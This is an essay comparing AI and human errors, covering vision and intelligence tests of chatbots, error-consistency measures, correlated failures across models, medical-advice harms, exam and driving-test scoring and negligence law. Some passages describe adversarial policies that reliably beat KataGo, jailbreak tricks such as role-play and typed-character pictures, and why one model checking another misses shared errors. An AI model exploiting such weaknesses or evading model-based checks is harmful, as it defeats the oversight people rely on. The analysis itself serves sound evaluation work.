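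The task of joining numbers and letters is more informative, because all five chatbots failed it. About 16% of the South African employees also failed it, so healthy working people make this mistake too. Claude described the correct path in words but failed to draw it, which suggests that drawing was at least part of the obstacle. Another critic, Awwad, argued that these skills are irrelevant to the work that chatbots might do in a clinic, such as summarising medical papers. That argument is reasonable for summaries but weak for any task that involves reading a chart or a scan.

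A test's threshold can mislead even when everyone taking the test is healthy. *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* describes a study of people from ethnic minorities in Britain, none of whom had cognitive problems. Only 52.5% of them reached the MoCA's threshold for normal, although more than 96% passed each of two other screening tests. People with less education or weaker English were less likely to pass. If the threshold misjudges nearly half of a group of healthy people, it can't be a reliable guide to software, which differs far more than those people do from the patients the threshold was meant for.

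### Eye tests and intelligence tests

In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) did a more careful study of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the best models in late 2024. They used 51 vision tests from clinics and psychology laboratories, with 1,586 images in all. They found published scores for healthy adults for 24 of the tests and collected scores from 60 adults online for the other 27. They sent each image in a separate request so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones, and most of the images could not have been in the models' training data.

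The researchers borrowed the clinical rule that a patient has a significant deficit if they score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By that rule, GPT-4o and Claude each had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests it could apply to, and Gemini had them on 16. On a bell curve, about 2% of healthy people fall below that line on any one test, so a healthy person who took 50 unrelated tests would fall below it about once, and 16 is far too many to be chance. But the rule only ranks a score against healthy people's scores, so it doesn't show how bad a failure is. If healthy adults average 98% on an easy test with a standard deviation of 1 point, somebody who scores 95% has a significant deficit.

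All three models did as well as people or better at naming ordinary objects, even from an outline or a silhouette, but much worse at comparing the lengths of lines or separating overlapping shapes. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), Storrs says that a person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, difficulty making out shapes that can follow damage to the brain's visual cortex. Most people with that condition also have trouble recognising objects. Some people in case reports recognise objects but struggle with simple shapes, as the models do, though Storrs calls this pattern "incredibly rare".

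Those case reports mean that the models' failures have a human precedent. That precedent doesn't help a warehouse manager decide whether to let a model compare the shapes of two machine parts, but the test score does, because it shows that the model is worse at matching shapes than nearly all healthy adults.

Comparing a model's score with a patient's is easier to justify than giving the model the same diagnosis. When a patient fails these tests, a doctor can use what happened to other patients to predict which everyday tasks will be difficult. Those predictions depend on how abilities are related in humans. Storrs suggests that the models fail because the captions in their training data name plenty of objects but rarely describe the exact length or position of a line, a cause that has no counterpart in a patient.

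Intelligence tests show an even wider split. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues adapted a standard adult intelligence test for six models from about the same period, and clinical psychologists marked the answers (*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, 2026). The models often reached the 99th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory. In perceptual reasoning, all but one were below the 1st percentile, and the exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was at the 10th. Averaging these results into a single IQ would hide the gap.

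The human test was also too easy at one end and too hard at the other to track further progress, so the researchers wrote a new one. Its memory questions, for example, use sequences of up to 1,600 items, compared with nine in the human version. After allowing for the difficulty of each question, they found that the odds of a right answer were more than 50 times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a question where the older model had an even chance, the newer one would be right about 98% of the time. But the models improved much more slowly at spotting what was missing from a picture.

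Most other recent results also suggest that basic vision remains a weakness. In *KidVis* (2026), children aged 6 and 7 averaged 95.32 on simple visual tasks, while GPT-5 scored 67.33. *BabyVision* (2026) reports a similar weakness on tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can do. However, *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 models did better than people on a test of mental imagery. It would therefore be wrong to make a general claim that AI systems see worse than children, or to assume that the deficits of 2024 have gone.

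### When a shared failure is a fair excuse

The fact that people fail too is sometimes a good reason to forgive an AI system. It is one when three conditions hold:

- The people who make the mistake are people we would trust with the task.
- The system makes the mistake no more often than they do.
- Somebody can notice the mistake and correct it before it does harm.

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI system to read meters from photographs. Swain and Guttmann estimate that trained staff misread a digital display about one time in 1,000. Suppose the system also misreads one photograph in 1,000, and the billing department queries any reading far out of line with the previous one. It would then be unreasonable to reject the system because it once took a 3 for an 8, since the company already accepts that error from its employees.

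If the system misread one photograph in 50, the employees' errors would no longer excuse it, even though each mistake would look just like one of theirs. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 readings without an error to be confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the company stopped querying odd readings because the system was "as good as a person", errors it used to catch would start to reach customers.

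Alexander's five-year-old fails the first condition for almost any job. Nobody asks a small child to practise law or prescribe medicine, so her mistakes can't be the standard for a system that does. The same applies to dreamers and to the drunk drivers in crash statistics. It also applies to a person with visual form agnosia if the job is to compare shapes, though not if it is to write contracts. The law's rules for children and for adults who lack capacity concern what to blame a person for, not whom to give a task.

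Inattentive adults are a harder case, because we do trust them with important work. We trust them partly because they can concentrate when it matters. A surgeon who is tired and misses a joke at breakfast is still a good surgeon if they are alert in the operating theatre. The relevant measure is how often people lapse when doing the task with their normal care. Most of the people in Wunderlich's poll who chose to walk to the car wash would have noticed by the time they arrived that they had left the car at home.

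A user who gets the same advice from a chatbot will probably notice too, so the car wash mistake meets the third condition. It does not meet the second condition for the models that made it every time, because most people got the question right.

Some AI systems have a setting that resembles concentration, which makes them reason at length before answering. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial models could tell which way each symbol on an eye chart was pointing. With longer reasoning, Grok became the most accurate of the four, at 96.6%, while Gemini improved from 43% to only 64.4%. A user who finds that Grok makes too many errors in its fast mode can switch to longer reasoning, though the answer may take up to eleven times as long. Gemini would still misread about a third of the symbols after the same switch.

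The eye chart also shows why errors can be hard to notice. In its fast mode, Gemini gave the same answer on repeated tries 96% of the time, even though most of its answers were wrong. Like Fixed, it repeated its errors rather than lapsing as a tired person does, and it tended to answer "right" whichever way a symbol pointed. Claude's errors tended towards "down", so a user who compared the two would have seen them disagree. The researchers found that agreement among the models was an almost perfect guide to accuracy on this task, even without an answer key.

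A system may still be worth using even if one of its failures doesn't meet these conditions. The meter-reading system might misread twice as many displays as the staff do but save the company enough money to pay for checking every bill. The reasons for using it would then be the savings and the checks, not the fact that some employees make the same mistake.

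## Are an AI's failures like human failures?

An AI system can have the same error rate as the people it replaces but carry different risks, as Fixed and Random did. For example, if the electricity company's system misreads only one unusual make of meter, installing more of those meters will raise the system's error rate but not the staff's.

An error rate also doesn't measure whether the mistakes were predictable, how much harm they do or how many happen at once. AI systems and people can differ on all of these, even when they make the same number of mistakes.

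### Failing on the same items

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of whether two observers fail on the same items, which they call error consistency. Two accurate observers will agree on most items even if they work in completely different ways, because each is usually right. The measure therefore compares their actual agreement with the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance:

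*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracies, and *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. The result, κ (kappa), is 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same items, 0 if their errors overlap as much as would be expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less than that.

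Suppose a clerk and an AI system each answer 95 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the questions.

| Questions both get wrong | Questions with the same outcome | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 92 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 94 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 100 | 1 |

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image-recognition networks and to people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and a standard network called ResNet-50. It was about the same, 0.066, between people and a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. Between the two networks, κ was 0.711, so they made very similar errors, which had little in common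 with people's errors.

Newer image models are closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025), a test using distorted pictures, found values between 0.15 and 0.45. People also differ a good deal from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), pairs of people averaged 0.489 on one set of images, but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) re-analysed an earlier comparison and confirmed that people are more consistent with each other than models are with people, but the margins of error were too wide to show which models were the most humanlike.

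*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that κ must fall towards zero when a model is very accurate, which makes the measure less useful for such models. Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a model gets 99, and the person also gets the model's one wrong picture wrong. The model meets claim (b), since it makes no mistake that the person doesn't make, but κ is only 0.08. A low κ is good evidence that two observers make different errors only if both make plenty of errors.

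Kelly and colleagues compared the accuracy of people and language models on different kinds of question. Their human raters did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and best on vision (84%). The models did best on mathematics and rule-following (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Only the order of the categories is comparable, because the human scores include questions that the researchers later dropped from the exam.

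An office can't safely let an AI system handle the forms people find easy alone and give the hard ones to a senior colleague, as it might with new staff. In the final exam, models did no better on the questions that all four raters had solved (89%) than on those that one rater had missed (93%).

Making different errors from an AI system can also help people check its work. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to tell real images from synthetic ones that someone might submit as legal evidence. Across 999 images, any two models' successes and failures correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, but any one model's correlated with people's at only 0.26 to 0.34. A lawyer who doubts a model's verdict may therefore learn more by asking a person than by asking another model, if the person is reasonably good at the task.

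### Mistakes that institutions expect

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that weirdness, rather than frequency or severity, sets AI mistakes apart. People have had thousands of years to learn what kinds of mistakes other people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments so that none is left inside the patient.

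These precautions work because human mistakes follow patterns. They tend to come at the edge of a person's knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Mistakes also often come with a warning, since a person who is bad at calculus is likely to answer some questions with "I don't know".

According to Schneier and Sanders, the mistakes of language models lack these patterns. A model might be as likely to output that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong, and its wording would be equally confident either way. A company that wants business advice from a model has to make sure that it can identify what makes a product profitable, and also that it won't make basic errors about what money is.

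Results from Humanity's First Exam support part of this. The errors were mostly visual, so they were not spread evenly over subjects. But within a family of four prompts, a model that failed one was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on just one prompt and answered the other three correctly all six times. A person who couldn't do one calculus problem would rarely get three others like it right every time.

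Different models tended to fail on the same prompt, though, so the failures were not random. In one family of four versions of a spatial reasoning prompt, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, and that version accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failures. Reviewers had checked that all four versions followed the same logic. A developer could find such a prompt by testing many models on many variations, but a manager who relied on knowing how people go wrong probably wouldn't find it.

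The models also gave little warning. Kelly and colleagues used another AI model to review the failed answers. By its count, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases reviewed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second AI judge found lower rates but ranked the three companies in the same order. The judges did not look for doubt in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether an answer that expresses doubt is more likely to be wrong.

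Some AI errors resemble human ones. Schneier and Sanders mention that models can give very different answers when a question changes slightly, as people do in opinion polls. Models also tend to guess familiar names and to lose track of the middle of a long document. Some tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, would also work on people, but spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed characters would not.

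*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives more systematic evidence of a resemblance. It compared people with 46 language models on everyday reasoning and found that they often made the same errors. In one item, the correct completion of "The soup gets" was "colder", but both people and models tended to give a different answer. Inattention doesn't fully explain the human errors, because people who saw the questions again tended to get similar results. When asked about an event that never happened, three of Kelly and colleagues' four raters named a real treaty, which is a kind of mistake people associate with chatbots.

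Remedies for human mistakes don't always work on a model, even when its mistakes are humanlike. Rotating dealers works because a rested dealer makes fewer mistakes than a tired one, but a fresh copy of a model will be no better than the copy it replaces. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question in several slightly different ways and combining the answers, which would annoy a person. The exam results suggest that this would catch many errors, since most failures affected only one version of a question, but it wouldn't catch errors that a model makes however the question is worded.

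### Average quality and severe harm

How weird a mistake is isn't a reliable sign of how much harm it can do, since even an ordinary mistake can kill a patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured the severity of errors in medical advice, using 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for help. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for their benefits and potential harms. An AI model made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a necessary one.

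They tested 31 models, along with an imaginary adviser that only ever offers reassurance.

| | Severe errors in 100 cases | Cases with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 12 to 15 | 9% |
| Reassurance only | 29 | 29% |
| Worst models | 40 | 22% |

The worst models made more severe errors than the adviser that did nothing, but in fewer cases, so they must often have made several in the same case. A patient would be more likely to come to serious harm with the adviser that did nothing, despite its lower total.

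Ten internal medicine physicians also worked on 30 of the cases without AI. The average model beat them by 15.6 percentage points on completeness, the share of cases in which a plan included every important action. On safety, which was scored by giving severe errors more weight than mild ones, the strongest model beat the physicians by 9.7 points, but the weakest models were 19.2 points behind them. A hospital that knew only that AI models write more complete plans than doctors could buy one that is much less safe than its own doctors.

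The safety score combines mild, moderate and severe errors, so this comparison doesn't show how often the physicians made severe ones. The physicians were also generalists, answering questions that another doctor had decided to send to a specialist, and specialists would presumably have set a higher baseline.

Scores on general tests of AI ability only partly predicted safety. The strongest correlations were between 0.61 and 0.64, which leaves about 60% of the variation in safety among models unexplained.

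About 77% of the severe errors were ordinary omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. A doctor might notice advice to take a dangerous drug but overlook a missing test, because the plan would still look much like a complete one. The strict grading often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it, so the figures are better for comparing advisers than for predicting how many patients would be harmed.

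People also leave things out, but not always the same things as an AI. In a 2026 version of the study, 101 physicians wrote plans, some with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all the assistant's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the assistant did.

### A thousand people and a thousand copies

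Suppose 1,000 people each do a task once a day, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. On average ten will fail each day. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3, so there will usually be between 7 and 13 failures. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one AI model replace them, each with the same 1% chance of failing, but the copies always fail together. The average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 copies fail on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

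Correlated failure doesn't have to be complete to matter. If *n* workers each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two workers' failures is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

σ = √(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*])

| Correlation between any two workers | Average failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
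| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the spread. This matters little if each failure costs a shop a small refund, because the costs average out over the year, but it matters a lot if a company has only enough staff to correct 30 mistakes a day. The insurance system that always gets flood questions wrong is closer to the second case. In most weeks it misleads a few customers, but after a flood, thousands may ask about their cover on the same day and get wrong answers.

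Real workers and models both fall between the two extremes. Employees who learned from the same faulty manual will make the same mistake, and copies of a model don't always fail together. On Humanity's First Exam, about half of the models' shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong every time. The rest came from prompts that a model sometimes got right, so copies of it would often have disagreed on them.

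Using different models reduces the problem less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two large collections. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the second, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

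People might also choose the same tempting wrong answer, so these figures don't show that models are more alike than people are. Geirhos and colleagues compared the two in image recognition and found that pairs of networks were more consistent with each other than pairs of people were in all three of their main experiments.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement between models may be justified, since an unqualified applicant should do badly everywhere. The researchers cite an argument that applicants may benefit on average when firms use the same model, because about as many people get jobs and those the model favours have more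 offers to choose from. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low has few other chances of an interview.

The same overlap weakens the common practice of having one model check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same error when they judge whether a claim is true:

shared errors = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

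Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the models' chances of accepting a false claim. With chances of 10% and 5%, 0.5% of false claims will get past both models if their errors are independent, and 5% will if their errors overlap as much as possible. The second model is equally accurate in both cases, but it catches 95% of the first model's errors when the errors are independent and only half of them when the overlap is greatest.

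Gorbett and colleagues then compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the judgements another way, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models made so many errors that about half of the shared ones would have happened by chance, so a more accurate checker may help more than one that differs more from the model it checks. Wu and colleagues found a modest benefit from using a different model to review medical advice. A model that reviewed another model's plan improved it by 2.6 points more than a model that reviewed its own.

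How often all models fail on the same question depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 17 models in one comparison failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between the models. But on each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right.

### Repairing a shared fault

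One advantage of shared faults is that a developer can fix them everywhere at once. If a model misunderstands flood cover, the developer can correct it and update all 1,000 copies overnight, whereas 1,000 clerks with the same misunderstanding would all have to be retrained. People will also notice the fault sooner, because 1,000 complaints on one day attract more attention than ten complaints a day. This is a good reply to concerns about shared faults when the harm is reversible and the repair is complete, but a complete repair can be difficult, as it has been for programs that play the board game Go.

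The best Go programs play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacking programs that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, without playing good Go. They steer the game towards a position in which KataGo has a large ring of stones and fails to detect that the ring is in danger. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against this attack. Many players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness.

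An error rate measured on ordinary cases doesn't apply when someone can choose the cases. KataGo's excellent record was accurate for ordinary opponents, who weren't looking for this weakness, but an opponent who knows about it can exploit it in almost every game. Similarly, a customer who discovered a wording that gets the insurance company to approve false claims could use it repeatedly and tell others.

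According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the same kind of attack also works on several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A player who got a second opinion from one of them could have received the same bad advice.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions based on the attack to its training, and later versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). *Beyond the Board*, a summary of that work, reports that one of them won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. When KataGo searched 16 times as many positions before each move, the attacker still won 27%. The developer added more examples to the training, but another new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used the longer search. That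 attacker used a variation on the original attack that looks much the same to a person.

Tseng and colleagues tried two other defences. They put KataGo through nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender resisted the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% of its games against it. They also built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in case the fault lay in the older type that KataGo used. It lost to the same kind of attack. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that plays this way.

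According to KataGo's training site, the project released its first version with transformer support in July 2026 and began switching its self-play to transformer networks in August. These networks are stronger than the old ones, but the 2024 experiments give little reason to expect that the change alone will remove the weakness.

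## How do exams, licences and courts decide which failures are acceptable?

Exam boards, driving examiners and courts rarely decide which human mistakes to tolerate by asking how the median person performs. An examiner may pass nearly everyone or hardly anyone, and a court can hold a doctor liable for an omission that is normal throughout the profession. These institutions allow for human limits, but mostly the limits of people who are good enough for the task.

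### How examiners choose a pass mark

A norm-referenced rule, such as failing the bottom fifth of each medical school class, would fail competent students in a strong year and pass incompetent ones in a weak year. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* warns of both risks.

Many professional exams instead use the Angoff method, which is criterion-referenced. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* lists among its examples Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam and the General Medical Council's tests for foreign doctors who want to practise in Britain.

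*Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* describes the procedure. A panel of judges imagines a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass. For each question, every judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. A judge who finds this difficult can picture 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get the question right. The organisers then average the judges' estimates for each question and add up the averages:

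pass mark = *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the average estimate for the first question, and so on up to question *n*. Suppose three judges set the pass mark for a five-question test on giving medicines to patients.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checking the patient's identity | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
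| 2. Working out a dose from body weight | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3. Recognising a side effect | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4. Spotting two drugs that are dangerous together | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5. Recording the dose | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Total | 3.75 | 3.65 | 3.40 | 3.60 |

The pass mark is 3.6 out of 5, so a candidate needs four right answers. The calculation doesn't use the candidates' results, so everybody could pass or everybody could fail.

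The method still involves a comparison with people and allows for some human failure. The judges expect a borderline nurse to miss question 4 more often than not, and that lowers the pass mark. But they count only the failures of someone they would accept as a nurse, so the pass mark would stay the same even if half the people in the exam room had never studied nursing.

Some specialists think even this allowance is too generous. Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, argue that the pass mark should depend on how important it is to know the answer, not on how hard borderline candidates find the question. For example, if the two drugs in Question 4 can kill a patient, the fact that many barely competent nurses would miss the danger is a reason to train them better, not to lower the pass mark.

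The result also depends on the panel. Judge A alone would set the pass mark at 3.75, and Judge C alone would set it at 3.4. On a 100-question exam with the same mix of questions, those pass marks would be 75 and 68, so a candidate with 70 would fail under Judge A's mark and pass under Judge C's. Changing the method can matter even more. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* (Yim and Shin, 2020), 16 nursing professors applied the Angoff method to two mock versions of the Korean nursing exam and set pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8, compared with the traditional 60%.

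Nobody can check independently which pass mark was right. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* considers it practically impossible to estimate a minimally acceptable person's chance of answering each question correctly, and describes choosing a pass mark as policy-making rather than mathematics. That criticism is fair, but the choice isn't arbitrary, because the judges have to say what they expect of a competent person on each question, and other people can then dispute their estimates.

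An AI system could take the same exam, but its score might not mean what a person's would. Suppose a nurse misses only question 4 and an AI system misses only question 1. Both score 4 out of 5 and pass. The judges expected mistakes like the nurse's, but they thought nine in ten borderline nurses would get question 1 right, which is about checking who the patient is. This difference is visible in the estimates used to set the pass mark, but not in the total score.

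### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The five-question test hides the system's mistake because its scoring is compensatory, meaning that good answers to some questions make up for bad answers to others. The Uniform Bar Exam is also compensatory, so GPT-4's multiple-choice answers could offset the weaker essays that pulled down its percentile. With conjunctive scoring, a candidate has to pass every part separately.

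The theory test for British learner drivers is conjunctive, meaning that candidates must pass both parts. A driver who knows all the rules but doesn't notice a child stepping into the road is still dangerous. According to AutoviaTest (2026), candidates need 43 out of 50 on the multiple-choice questions and 44 out of 75 on the part in which they spot hazards in video clips. Someone who gets every multiple-choice question right but scores only 40 on the clips fails, even though their total of 90 is higher than the 87 of a candidate who just passes both parts.

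Compensatory scoring is reasonable when a person's strengths can make up for their weaknesses at work. A translator who is slow but very accurate may be as useful as one who is fast and needs some correction. But compensatory scoring is a poor choice when one weakness, such as failing to identify the patient, can ruin everything else.

Conjunctive scoring, which requires a pass on every part of an exam, can fail competent people because each extra part is another chance to make a mistake, as is each extra step in a long task. Examiners can reduce this problem by allowing retakes or by requiring a separate pass only on the few parts that matter most.

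The equivalent for an AI system would be a separate pass mark for each kind of error that could do serious harm. In the medical study described earlier, the best models made severe errors in 9% of cases. A hospital might want a separate pass mark for such errors because the average quality of the advice could improve while that 9% stayed the same.

### Fifteen small faults or one serious one

Britain's practical driving test combines the two kinds of scoring. A candidate can pass with up to 15 "driving faults", often called minors, but fails for a single serious or dangerous fault, according to the government's *Driving test faults and your result*. A serious fault is potentially dangerous, and a dangerous fault involves actual danger to people or property.

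The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the test, tells examiners how to distinguish them in its *Guide to assessment and marking*. One example is a candidate pulling out at a junction.

| What the candidate does | Type of fault |
|---|---|
| Looks, but misjudges the distance of an approaching vehicle, which has to slow down a little | Driving fault |
| Doesn't look properly, and so would be unaware of anyone who might be there | Serious fault |
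| Doesn't look properly and misjudges an approaching vehicle so badly that the examiner has to act to prevent a collision | Dangerous fault |

The first candidate inconvenienced another driver. The second may have inconvenienced nobody but still fails, because pulling out without looking is safe only when the road happens to be empty. An AI system that never checks a customer's identity could likewise have a clean record if every customer so far had been honest.

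To judge a possibly serious fault, an examiner imagines that the rest of the drive was perfect and asks whether this fault alone should fail the candidate. For a small fault, the examiner imagines that the candidate already has 15 small faults and asks whether one more of this kind could justify a fail. If it couldn't, the examiner doesn't record it.

Repetition can also turn a small fault into a serious one. A driving-test candidate who makes ten different minor faults can pass, while one who forgets to check the mirrors ten times may fail. Under this rule, Fixed, the insurance system that always gets flood questions wrong, would do worse than Random, whose errors are scattered. The rule makes sense for drivers because nobody can take over each time they need to check a mirror, whereas an insurance company can give the flood questions to somebody else.

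None of these rules refers to how other candidates drive. The pass rate is close to half, but only by coincidence. *Driving test centre pass rates* (2026), a summary of the official data by the driving school Drive Johnson's, gives 1,000,043 passes in 1,998,621 tests for 2025–26, or 50.0%. In June 2026, candidates failed 48 of every 100 tests, according to the government's *Driving test marking, faults and results*. In 2025–26, candidates aged 17 to 20 passed 57.4% of their tests and those aged 60 or over passed 37.2%. At Gairloch, a remote Scottish test centre, 24 of 27 tests were passes, which couldn't have happened if examiners passed only the better half at each centre.

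The driving test's pass rate is 50.0%, so the median test is on the borderline and an AI driver "as good as the median candidate" would barely pass. The lowest-performer baseline would be useless, because candidates fail about a million tests a year and an AI driver could hardly make a mistake at a junction that no learner had made. Not looking properly at junctions is first on the government's list of reasons for failing, and examiners fail candidates for it even though it is common.

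A single drive of about 40 minutes is weak evidence of reliability, though. Someone with a one-in-five chance of making a serious fault on any drive would pass four times in five. Examiners partly get around this by assuming that a person who looks carefully at several junctions understands why it matters and will look at others too. That assumption wouldn't be justified for an AI system that passed the same test, and there would be no good reason to test it for only 40 minutes.

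### The careful person in court

Courts judge failures after they happen. In a negligence case, they compare what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful person would have done. That person is imagined, as in the Angoff method, and English judges decided early on that the imagined person would not share the defendant's weaknesses.

The case was *Vaughan v. Menlove*, in 1837. Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land, and over five weeks his neighbours repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire. His stock was insured, and when advised to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He made a kind of chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The stack heated up until it caught fire, and the fire destroyed his barn and stables, and then Vaughan's two cottages.

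Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. If he had, they said, he shouldn't be held liable for the misfortune of not being more intelligent. Chief Justice Tindal replied that this would leave "so vague a line as to afford no rule at all", because judgement varies from person to person as much as the length of their feet. The court continued to require the caution of a person of ordinary prudence, and Menlove lost.

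An AI company might similarly say that its system did as well as its training allowed. That would be no defence under the reasoning in *Vaughan v. Menlove*. Someone whose house burns down suffers the same loss whether or not the person or system responsible could have done better.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that legal liability depends on what would be blameworthy in "the average man", by which he meant someone of ordinary intelligence and prudence, not the median person. Courts don't have to accept whatever most people do. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) cites *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case in Washington State, in which the court held that following their profession's usual standard did not protect eye doctors who had failed to test for glaucoma. Under that ruling, a system that matched the median eye doctor would also have been negligent.

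Inexperience is no excuse either. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Mrs Weston, a learner driver, panicked after a bend and hit a lamp post, breaking the knee of Mr Nettleship, the friend who was teaching her. She argued that a learner should have a lower standard to meet. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, qualified driver, even though nobody could have expected her to reach it. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University's teaching page *Nettleship v Weston* draws the same conclusion for junior and student health workers, who have to reach the minimum level that a patient's safety requires.

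Mrs Weston also argued that Nettleship had accepted the risk by getting into a learner's car. The court disagreed, since he had first checked that her insurance covered passengers. Lord Denning thought this defence required the injured person to have agreed, openly or by implication, to give up the right to sue. Knowing about the risk, or even being willing to take it, was not enough. This suggests that an AI company could not lower the standard just by calling a system experimental or warning users that it makes mistakes.

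A 2026 High Court case applied the rule to car maintenance. Zoe Haines, who was 20, had put far too much oil in her engine, and her car began to smoke and lose power on a main road in Cornwall. She pulled over, but the car stuck out into the road, and there was a collision with another driver, Ross Talbott. According to Solicitors Journal's *Haines v Talbott*, the judge held Talbott 70% responsible, because he had failed to react to clear signs of a hazard, and Haines 30%. i-law's *Road traffic accidents and contributory negligence* (2026) describes the decision as an extension of *Nettleship v Weston*, since Haines was an inexperienced driver.

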